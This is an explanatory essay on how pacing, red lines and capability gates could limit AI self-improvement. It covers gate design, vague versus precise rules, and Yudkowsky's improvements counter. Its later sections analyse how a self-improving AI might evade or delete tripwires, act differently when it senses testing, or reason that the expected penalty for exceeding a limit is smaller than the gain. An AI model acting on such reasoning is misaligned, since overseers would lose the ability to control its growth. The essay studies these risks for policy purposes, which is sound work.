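# Turning "don't get too smart yet" into workable limits on the release and self-improvement of AI systems

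## What the instruction asks for, and what a gate consists of

"Don't get too smart yet" is an informal version of a request that many people in the AI industry made during 2026, that AI systems stop gaining ability, or gain it more slowly, until people have reliable ways to control them. People in the field usually call the slowdown "pacing". Both requests need to be much more specific before someone can apply them as rules to a particular system on a particular day. Many of the concrete proposals use a gate, which is a rule that blocks a named step (training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it) until someone shows that a stated condition holds.

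A person can give the instruction to the AI system, to the company that builds it, or to the state. Giving it to the system means typing it into a prompt or training the system to hold back, and the result then depends on how well the system can estimate and restrain its own abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026),קalled on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Within about a week, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered tentative proposals for US regulation.

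OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) comes closest to the wording of the instruction. It calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI that is far more able than humans. OpenAI would raise the limits as confidence in safety techniques increases and as people's own capabilities grow, which corresponds to the "yet" in the instruction. "Too smart" is much less settled, because OpenAI names a measure but no value at which development should stop. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that this was "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot; NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) has the full text.

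Ten years ago people in the field were discussing a different limit, the point at which AI's ability might level off by itself. The Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines for AI research, include one on "capability caution", which says that since experts disagree, nobody should make strong assumptions about how capable AI can become. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, asked several researchers about this principle. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville defended it as ordinary worst-case planning, while Guruduth Banavar of IBM liked it because he did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". The proposals of 2026 concern a ceiling that people would choose, which is what Banavar wanted to avoid.

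Such a ceiling need not affect the systems already in use. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today. But stopping would not necessarily hold ability fixed, because a finished model can keep becoming more capable.

### How a frontier model comes about

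Development begins with pre-training. The developer has a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, and corrects the values after each error. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage, and it grows with computing power, data and better methods. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next token. OpenAI favours this measure and describes it as its "closest approximation of model IQ". If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i* in a text of *N* tokens, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

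Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come next. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program grades the attempts, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. These methods can make a model much better at programming, mathematics or long chains of actions without any new pre-training, and without improving its perplexity on ordinary text. This is one reason to use perplexity only alongside other evaluations, as OpenAI proposes.

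The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. Staff use it to write code, run experiments and produce training data. This work doesn't change the model, but it can speed up development of the next one. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

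Releasing a model lets outsiders build harnesses, meaning software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts, and they sometimes get more out of it than its developer did. Competitors can also learn from the model, for instance through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. The estimated difference covers every way of following a leader, including published ideas and theft, so release accounts for only some of it.

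Even with its parameter values frozen, a model can do more when it may compute for longer on each task. Inference depth is the limit on how many reasoning tokens, agent steps, nested calls or hours it may use. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and a reliable check can pick out a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or about 64% for 20 attempts. Real attempts tend to fail in similar ways, so the gain is often smaller, but a model still has no single level of ability independent of the computation and tools it is given.

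### Recursive self-improvement

Much of the demand for limits comes from fear that internal deployment will lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The process is "full" when no human takes part. Companies define the term differently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some apply it whenever AI contributes any feedback to a model's improvement, and others only when AI improves the model autonomously. Anthropic's usage in June fell in between, referring to systems that design and build their own successors "with little human input", as Scientific American put it.

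Self-improvement in the broad sense has been going on for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that people routinely use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. By September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the earlier figures on code fall far short of showing "a great leap", though they do show that the technology is helpful.

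Arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose that people's share of the work takes a fraction *h* of the time now needed to develop a new model, and that people and AI work in turn. Even if AI did the rest instantly, development would be at most 1/*h* times as fast, which is twice as fast for *h* = 0.5 and ten times as fast for *h* = 0.1. A company whose AI instantly did 26% of the work, measured in time, would therefore speed up by about 35% at most. Anthropic's 26% is a share of work led, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. But the bound rises steeply as *h* shrinks, and at *h* = 0 it disappears, leaving only chips, electricity and the running time of experiments to limit the speed. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, made the same point to the Los Angeles Times, saying that the more of the work AI does, the faster it goes, because AI operates so much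 more quickly than people.

Someone can want limits on AI self-improvement without expecting it to become self-sustaining. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) distinguishes weak recursion, which is AI-assisted research, from "strong recursion", the policy writer Dean W. Ball's term for the self-sustaining version. Leicht thinks weak recursion alone might move faster than institutions can respond.

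The definition determines what a rule would forbid. A ban on any AI contribution to the next model would outlaw everyday programming practice at every large developer. A company could satisfy a ban on only the full loop by keeping one employee to approve each step, however little that employee understood. A narrower rule could target recursive fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model over repeated rounds on data, grades or training code that the model or its predecessor produced. A rule could also target the timing of the loop. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

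### The six parts of a gate

A usable gate has six parts: the quantity measured, the threshold, the test procedure, the stage at which the gate applies, who decides, and the action that follows. The hypothetical case below illustrates them.

A developer has finished training a model, and its engineers want to start using it. The quantity measured is how many of 40 research tasks the model completes without help. Each task would take a skilled researcher about two days. The threshold is 20 tasks. Under the test procedure, the model gets five attempts at each task, with the same tools as the staff and $200 of computing per attempt. A task counts as completed if any attempt passes a check that the testers wrote beforehand. The stage is internal deployment, so nobody may use the model for ordinary work until the test is over. The decider is an outside assessor, who runs the test and signs the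 result. If the model completes 20 or more tasks, the action is to block engineers from using it to work on its successor until the company has set up monitoring and the assessor has confirmed that the monitoring catches deliberately planted sabotage.

Small changes to one part can make the others ineffective. With one attempt per task instead of five, the same model might complete 14 tasks and stay under the threshold. That is a change in elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. If the developer moves the testing stage to public release, the model may have spent months working on its successor before anyone tests it. Without the action, a score of 35 doesn't require the developer to do anything.

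Developers already publish rules roughly like this. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. These frameworks often rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified, seriously harmful thing or help someone do it. Other gates rely on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given step is safe enough to take. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes one such scheme in order to criticise it. That scheme covers the six parts fairly completely, while OpenAI's proposal leaves several of them unfinished.

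| Part | Safety-case-based pacing, as Westover describes it | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | How convincing the company's argument is that the model will not cause harm or escape control | Perplexity, alongside other evaluations |
| Threshold | The auditors' judgement that the argument convinces | Successive capability thresholds, with no values |
| Test procedure | Review of the argument | Open, though the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the model |
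| Stage | Before deployment | Open |
| Decider | Third-party auditors | Open; society should settle how far AI may exceed people |
| Action | The company halts development until it has dealt with the auditors' concerns | No progress past a threshold until the developer demonstrates sufficient safeguards |

Westover's two main objections concern different parts of a gate. The first is about the stage at which the gate applies. A gate at deployment does nothing about, say, a thief who steals a company's algorithmic discoveries. It may also act too late, like a driver who brakes only near the edge of a cliff and finds that the brakes are weaker than expected. The second objection is about what the gate measures. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so Westover expects auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgement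 while the pressure to continue is strong. An earlier gate would partly address the first objection, but the second would still apply.

### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Leicht, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, complains that when people call for pacing, "no one knows what that means" or how anyone would put it into operation. He thinks this hurts the cause politically, because opponents attack pacing for things its supporters do not want, and supporters promise benefits it would not bring. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, also treat the meaning of the word as a question to settle before anyone judges the policy. AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. That definition is usable, but whoever applies it still has to specify the level.

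Leicht sorts the mechanisms into three kinds. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, mainly computing power. Safety gates are standards a developer must meet before developing further. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. He thinks lasting restraint would combine all three in sequence.

The six parts apply to each of these limits, but the first part, the quantity measured, differs. An input limit's quantity is the easiest to measure, because chips and calculations can be counted, but they are a stand-in for ability, and Leicht warns that such limits look easy to game. A safety gate measures ability, or the evidence for safeguards, and sets no minimum time, so a developer that meets every standard quickly may proceed quickly. A speed limit needs a measure of ability and a period over which to compare it, so an error in the measure affects both the starting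 point and the end point. It would also restrain a developer whose safeguards were excellent. Leicht accepts this because he wants pacing to give society and its defenders time to react, and someone could favour that while opposing substantive safety rules.

Other writers define pacing and speed limits differently. ChinaTalk's analysis does not count a rule that makes companies hold finished models back from the public as pacing, since it does not slow the growth of capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's), speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. His speed limits target one process and are separate from pacing, whereas Leicht's cover progress from any source. Forethought's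 *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* places development speed limits inside a company's own safety framework, together with sign-off by a responsible third party on any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses a broader term, "capability restraint", and says the hard questions are whether its various forms are feasible and desirable in practice, above all between countries.

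Leicht expects governments to act whether or not anyone has worked out these details. He predicts that if officials ask for a clever way to slow AI down and nobody has one, they will resort to a blunt measure: shutting down a laboratory or two, banning the deployment of new models, or calling in the chief executives to tell them that recursive self-improvement is now banned. An executive given that last order would still need to know whether it covered an engineer asking a model to fix a bug in the training code.

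## The argument that informal limits on intelligence cannot be applied

An executive who has to obey a ban on recursive self-improvement at least knows roughly which activity the ban concerns. "Don't get too smart yet" offers less to go on. The argument that nobody can apply it runs as follows:

1. There is no single quantity that "smart" refers to.
2. "Too" implies a threshold, but the sentence contains none.
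3. "Yet" implies that the limit will lift one day, but the sentence contains no condition for lifting it.
4. Nobody has the job of deciding whether a system has become too smart.
5. Nothing in particular happens if it has.
6. People can apply a limit only if they can tell, for a particular step in development, whether the limit forbids that step and what happens if someone takes it anyway.
7. Therefore nobody can apply this limit.

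If one model is better at mathematics and another at persuading people, which is smarter depends on how much weight someone gives each ability. This is true even though abilities tend to rise together as models improve. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would give a single number, but it misses much of what training after pretraining adds.

"Too smart" also leaves open what the system is too smart for. One company's security staff might be able to contain a model that another's could not, so the threshold depends on the safeguards as well as the model.

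The simplest way to make "yet" specific is to set a date. AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but its passing doesn't make a system safer. The alternative is to set a condition based on evidence, which someone then has to judge.

A company or government could quickly supply the missing decision-maker and consequence by appointing a panel and giving it enforcement powers. The argument depends mostly on its claim about what applying a limit requires. Courts apply vague limits every day, so that claim needs more defence than it usually gets.

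### Small steps and their sum

Even with an agreed measure, a limit without a threshold runs into what philosophers call the sorites problem, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating that reasoning implies that a million grains are not a heap either. For AI, let A(*n*) mean "a system at ability level *n* is acceptable". If A(0) is true, and A(*n*) always implies A(*n* + 1), then A(*N*) is true for every *N*, however large.

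A developer can act on this reasoning without stating it, by comparing each new model only with the previous one. Suppose every release is 2% better on the agreed measure, and nobody considers 2% reckless. After 100 releases, the model scores about 7.2 times as high as the first (1.02¹⁰⁰). A rule that allowed at most a 20% improvement over a fixed reference model would permit nine such releases and block the tenth.

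Philosophers still disagree about where the heap argument goes wrong. Some think there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, but that nobody can know it. Others think the claim that one more grain makes no difference is only almost true each time, and that the small shortfalls add up. Lawmakers don't have to settle this, because they can pick a number. For example, an age limit of eighteen is easy to apply, even though nobody believes that people acquire good judgement overnight on that birthday.

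The essay *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* says the AI industry has already been through such a series. Early proposals would have forbidden AI systems from acting independently online. Developers then began selling browsing and code execution as features, and the debate shifted to permissions and monitoring. The essay doesn't establish that each of these steps was a mistake, and it allows that existing safety methods may mostly work. Moving a line would be reasonable after experience had shown a step to be harmless, but outsiders will struggle to distinguish that from gradual erosion of the limit unless someone wrote down beforehand what would count as harm.

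### Two tests for a prohibition

A prohibition is workable only if two independent assessors, given the same facts, would reach the same verdict and could do so before the developer takes the step in question.

Some proposals would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects that a ban defined by the worst outcome cannot operate until after the damage is done. It prefers the approach of nuclear arms control, which uses quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that carries 500 kg over 300 km. (The missile figures come from export guidelines, not a treaty.) Inspectors can weigh the nuclear material and agree on the result before anyone builds a bomb. The paper's suggested equivalents for AI, offered only as illustrations, include autonomous replication and systematic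 deception, which inspectors cannot measure as physical quantities.

A limit can include a number and still be hard to apply. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises California's SB 53 as concerning risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Assessors can count deaths after an event, but beforehand they have to decide what is plausible, and the figure of 50 doesn't help them do that. Jackson and colleagues think that terms in developers' own thresholds, such as "meaningful uplift", are also not quantified enough to be enforced consistently.

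### The October 2025 statement against superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, is more specific than "don't get too smart yet". It asks for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Those two conditions specify "yet", and the preamble gives a rough description of "too smart" by describing superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

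Assessors could still disagree about every part of the statement. Thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the sponsors' own polling found 64% agreement with it, but there is no way to tell whether 64% in favour of going ahead would count as strong buy-in. Timing is also a problem because the ban covers development, and a developer cannot be sure before training how the finished system will compare with people.

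Dean Ball, who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, debated Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball argued that a ban on superintelligence would need a statute defining it, and that any definition would probably cover systems people want. He described an AI that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up several sciences including AI research, and reasons about law and writes code better than anyone. He expects such a system by about 2030 and doesn't expect it to pose the dangers that worry Tegmark. He thought legislators would, in practice, ban whichever model came after the next one.

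Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. Companies would have to convince independent experts that a powerful system met safety standards, for instance that it would stay under control and would not teach terrorists to make biological weapons. If a company couldn't, the experts would reject the system and the company could try again later.

Tegmark's version replaces one vague term with others. Someone still has to decide which systems need approval (his trigger is that plausible experts think a system could cause harm) and how convincing the evidence must be. But his version specifies who decides and what happens as a result. Two panels might disagree about the same model, but a company would know which panel's verdict counted. The analogy with medicines also moves the limit to a later stage, because regulators approve a drug before its sale, long after its development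 has begun. If developers needed a licence only to sell a system, they could still build it and use it internally.

Ball also objected that aviation regulators check many claims about an aircraft's parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine conforms to a technical standard, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the aircraft will never crash. Tegmark answered that a government can ask for an overall figure, such as flight hours until a failure, and let the company work out how to achieve it. Aircraft engineers can supply both kinds of evidence because they have decades of data on how parts fail, but developers of frontier AI have no comparable record.

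Supporters of the statement also deny that it needed to be a usable rule. According to thezvi, the writer Scott Alexander defended general statements of intent as a way for people to learn how widely others share a concern, with specific plans to follow. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners rightly demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. The history partly supports both. Campaigners did make their demand before anyone had defined the terms, but it became enforceable when the Factory Act of 1833 barred most British textile mills from employing children under nine and provided for inspectors.

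### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two nonprofits, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which they launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent signatories urge governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" limits, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers offer examples but endorse no particular line, and they leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". Four of their examples give quite different results under the two tests.

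| Example of a red line | Would assessors agree? | Could they decide beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may delegate nuclear launch authority to AI | Mostly, since they can read the command procedures | Yes, if a state gives them access |
| Nobody may deploy AI that is more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations | Only after settling which experts to compare it with and what counts as manipulation | In part: they can test persuasion before release, but manipulation depends on later use |
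| Nobody may develop or deploy AI able to copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation | On whether an authorisation exists, but probably not on "significantly" | Yes for the authorisation, though a routine signature might be enough |
| Nobody may develop AI that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of it | Doubtful, because a shutdown that works in a test may fail in a real emergency | Only by simulating the loss of control |

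The examples don't include superintelligence itself. Segerie, one of the campaign's two lead organisers, has explained that a red line should also cover the precursors of such a system, which is why the list includes self-improvement. This solves the problem of timing, since precursors come before superintelligence, but it again raises the question of what counts as self-improvement.

The organisers are more specific about enforcement. They envisage a treaty, national regulators that can license and penalise, and an international body to verify compliance. They also report that six areas of risk, including loss of control and offensive hacking, came up independently in every workshop. Agreement on these areas is a start, but governments that agree hacking by AI is dangerous can still disagree about whether any particular model is dangerous.

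In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his co-authors advocate red lines that are clear, obviously justified and universal. But they admit that one of their own examples, "advising on weapons of mass destruction", is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

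Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers about this directly in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people, whom they found through publications, conference workshops and recommendations, and interviewed the 25 who accepted for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Towards the end of each interview, they asked whether there were red lines in automated AI research that nobody should cross, or that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

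Opinion was divided, and even supporters saw difficulties in carrying the idea out. Of the 25 respondents, 20 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, so indifference to the risk doesn't explain the division. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, though respondents were often not asked about this directly.

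These numbers are not very reliable because the sample was small and not random, one author devised the categories alone, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions. The study is better evidence of which objections researchers find serious than of how many researchers hold them.

A forecaster at a nonprofit raised the most important objection here: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that sustains itself. If regulators draw the line at 80% on a particular set of programming tasks, assessors will agree about the score. But 15 participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and programming tasks mostly measure the ability to carry them out. Even if nobody cheats, a model could pass 80% and be little use for choosing experiments, while another could stay at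 75% and transform the field.

Others worried about acting too early or too late. One researcher at a frontier company thought developers might reach a threshold and find it "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have blocked progress for nothing. A former employee of such a company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which fairly describes what people gain and lose by replacing judgement with a number.

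### How developers can satisfy a precise rule and defeat its purpose

A threshold can miss its target from the start, as the forecaster objects, but it can also fail because people respond to it. Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Schools that teach to an exam push the score up, whereas a company near an AI threshold has an incentive to keep the measured number low while the ability behind it grows.

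*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes what the ban in the October statement could look like in practice. Its proposed treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary calculations of training), in order to stop progress towards superintelligence.

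Suppose that a developer trains one model a year with 9 × 10²³ operations, which is below the limit, and that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a rate chosen here for simplicity. After three years, the newest model is as capable as one that would have needed eight times the computation when the rule began, or 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, or the 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, both of which the rule would have prohibited. Yet every run complies with the rule, and the assessors agree on this before it starts.

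Scher and colleagues foresee this. They say that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they expect models trained at the limit to become more capable. They would therefore also restrict research into better methods and allow the parties to change the numbers. But then the precise rule works only if somebody makes imprecise judgements about which research advances towards superintelligence and when to change the numbers.

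### Vague limits that courts already apply

Legal scholars have long compared the two kinds of limit. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, before people act. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, an adjudicator decides afterwards what it required. Rules take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply, so the better choice depends on how often similar cases arise.

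If a rule costs *R* to write and *r* for each decision, and a standard costs *S* and *s*, the rule is cheaper over *n* decisions when *R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, or, where *s* is larger than *r*, when *n* > (*R* − *S*)/(*s* − *r*). To use invented figures, suppose the rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 for each decision, and the standard costs $1 million to write and $1 million for each decision. The rule is then cheaper from the tenth decision onward. Engineers ask models to fix bugs many times a day, so they need a rule about it. The largest training runs are few and differ from one another in important ways, which makes a standard more attractive for them.

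In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to doubt that rules can ever be completely precise. He argued that general terms have an "open texture", meaning they fit some cases clearly and leave others open. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which plainly covers a car but leaves somebody to decide about a toy car or roller skates. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and often they don't know what they want until an odd case turns up. A numerical AI rule also has doubtful cases, such as whether two linked training runs count as one.

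The law of negligence goes further, since its main requirement is that people take "reasonable care", and no statute lists what that involves. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Failing to spend $1,000 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $500,000 would be careless, because the expected loss is $5,000. People can usually follow the standard without a calculation, since past judgments, insurers and ordinary practice give them a fair idea of what a court would expect.

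Little of that support exists for frontier AI. Courts work out what reasonable care means from many accidents that society survives. The lawyer who criticises outcome-based bans thinks fuzzy terms are acceptable in ordinary law because a mistaken verdict does not end civilisation. Hand's formula also stops being useful when *L* is the loss of everything. Almost any probability above zero would then justify almost any burden, and the dispute would be entirely about *P*. The threat of damages adds little, because no company could pay them. A vague standard for catastrophic risk therefore needs someone to apply it in advance, as a licensing authority does.

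### What remains of the argument

The numbered argument is right about the sentence on its own, but it proves less about vague limits in general. "Too smart" has clear cases, just as "vehicle" does. A spam filter is not too smart, but a system that could defeat every attempt to shut it down would be if people had no other way to control it. Developers' actual decisions fall between those extremes. In these cases, a vague limit can still serve as an instruction to an adjudicator, who examines a proposed step before the developer takes it, gives reasons that can guide later decisions, and has the power to stop the step.

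Without an outside adjudicator, a company interprets the limit for itself. According to a second-hand report in a comment under *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level worker there within three months. Eleven said no and five said yes or probably. Anthropic then questioned the five again, but not the eleven. The commenter objected to this unequal scrutiny, which would tend to move the result toward "no" whatever the company intended. An outside assessor following a procedure written in advance would have questioned both groups again or neither.

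The essay also argues that lines without enforcement do harm, because people get used to seeing companies cross them. Karl von Wendt, who had asked in an earlier post where the red lines for AI should be, replied that nobody abandons criminal law because someone committed a murder. Both writers want enforcement, but they disagree about whether drawing lines is worthwhile before enforcement exists.

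Giving someone that power creates its own problems. Ball fears that under a ban only an officially approved group could do the research needed to find out whether superintelligence is safe, and that this group would become a monopoly or a global cartel. A panel would also still need something to measure. Without good evidence about a model, even a panel with full powers could stop a harmless one as easily as a dangerous one.

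## Giving the limit to the AI system itself

A developer could ask the model, rather than a panel, to apply the limit, since the model is present at every step of its own work. To obey "don't get too smart yet", a system that can edit its own code, choose its own training data or help build its successor would have to estimate how capable it is and predict how a proposed change would alter that. It would also have to prefer staying below the limit to whatever it could achieve above it.

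A model has no direct way to measure its own ability. It can try tasks or consult records of earlier attempts, but the results depend on tools and computing time that it may know little about. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models could often predict whether they would answer a question correctly, but were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task, and a system that has just become more capable will meet many of those.

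Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, was more optimistic. He thought an AI could misjudge its own intelligence but would not have the human bias towards overestimating it, so an instruction to "wait and be sure" would leave an ample margin. He was writing about a system that programmers would design by hand. Today's models learn from human writing and from graders who may reward confident answers, so their overestimates and underestimates may not balance out.

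Predicting the effect of a change is harder, partly because small risks add up. If each of a million small modifications has an independent one-in-a-million chance of disabling the limit, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. A system also faces a more basic obstacle in predicting what a much more able successor will do, similar to the one a weak chess player faces against a grandmaster. The player can predict that the grandmaster will win but not which moves the grandmaster will make, since anyone who could predict them would play just as well.

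The limit also competes with the system's other goals, because more ability helps with almost any of them. Suppose a system values finishing a task at 1,000 points, and an upgrade would raise its chance of success from 90% to 99%. The upgrade is worth 90 points, so a 50-point penalty for exceeding the limit wouldn't prevent it. A 200-point penalty would, but if the system loses the points only when somebody notices, which happens 30% of the time, the expected penalty is 60 points, again less than the upgrade is worth. A much larger penalty might make the system refuse harmless work because it could learn something by doing it.

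### Why past obedience is weak evidence

A system may have stayed below the limit because it prefers to, because it could not cross it, because it had no reason to, or because it recognised that people were testing it. Yudkowsky discusses Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had regarded it as a risk. He points out that the only safeguard was that the program could not improve very far, so the fact that it did no harm does not show how a more capable program of the same design would have behaved.

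Passing many trials gives only limited assurance that a system will keep to a limit. If a system passes 1,000 independent trials without a violation, its true violation rate could still be about 0.3%, because a system with that rate would pass them all about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million uses would produce roughly 3,000 violations. The calculation also assumes that later uses resemble the trials, which is not true for a limit on ability, because the trials test the present system and the worry is about a more able one.

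### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky also proposed a temporary limit of the kind the instruction asks for. He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it far exceeds human intelligence before anyone can respond. Under his proposal, an AI that became capable of this should wait while its programmers caught up on safety. He called the delay a "controlled ascent" and summarised it as "Slow down and ask for directions."

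For a primitive self-improving system, he thought ordinary code would be enough. The programmers add an "improvements counter" that goes up whenever the system creates or improves a rule of thumb, successfully adjusts a parameter or makes a discovery. If a normal day brings 1,000 improvements, the limits might be as follows:

| Improvements since a programmer last approved the system | What happens |
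|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers get an early alert |
| 50,000 | The system stops trying to improve itself but keeps running |
| 51,000 | The system saves its state and shuts down |

The code checks the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine could make many improvements in an hour. If the programmers leave for two weeks and the system works at its normal rate, it makes 14,000 improvements, which triggers the alert but not the stop. If the programmers watch a burst of progress and see nothing wrong, they can keep approving it so the system can continue at full speed.

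The counter is closer to a usable gate than much of what people proposed in 2026, because it specifies nearly every part of one. Its weakness is that it measures the number of improvements. Yudkowsky admits that it would miss a takeoff that showed up only in the quality of the improvements or needed fewer than 50,000. It also suits a program built from separate rules better than a neural network, where nobody can say which of the many adjustments in training are improvements. A company could count accepted code changes or finished experiments instead, but one good idea might matter more than thousands of those.

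Once the AI can read its own code, the counter may not last. The system might delete it, thinking it was a bug, or notice that something had switched off self-improvement and wonder whether that was bad. Yudkowsky concluded that safeguards beyond this point must be cooperative, meaning that the AI's own goals have to justify them. He therefore wanted the system to value self-improvement only as a means to being reliably good for people, and to believe that too much of it without outside guidance could have the opposite effect. At 50,000 unapproved improvements, the value of further growth would drop from, say, +1,000 to −100, and at 51,000 to −10,000. An AI that understood the reason for the limit might look for improvements that the counter had missed and report them.

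This addresses the problem of preference better than a penalty does, because the system no longer gains by evading the limit. But it assumes that programmers can give an AI a chosen goal and a chosen belief about its own fallibility, which they still can't do reliably. Yudkowsky also noticed that an AI able to understand fully why it should slow down would probably be sound enough not to need to. He thought a less complete understanding would be enough for an AI to obey a request to slow down.

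Yudkowsky thought that a permanent delay, or a series of delays that the AI came to see as an excuse for lost nerve, was "probably impossible to justify" in any sensible system of goals. A developer who tells an AI not to get too smart "yet", with no plan for lifting the limit, is in effect asking for that series. Yudkowsky also ruled out relying on limited intelligence as a lasting solution, since it might work very well for a while and then fail completely.

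### Stunting and tripwires

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered limits that don't need the AI's agreement. According to John Danaher's summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom divided ways of controlling an advanced AI into those that limit what it can do and those that shape what it is motivated to do. The first kind includes stunting and tripwires. He thought that either kind had to be in place before the AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be impossible to constrain.

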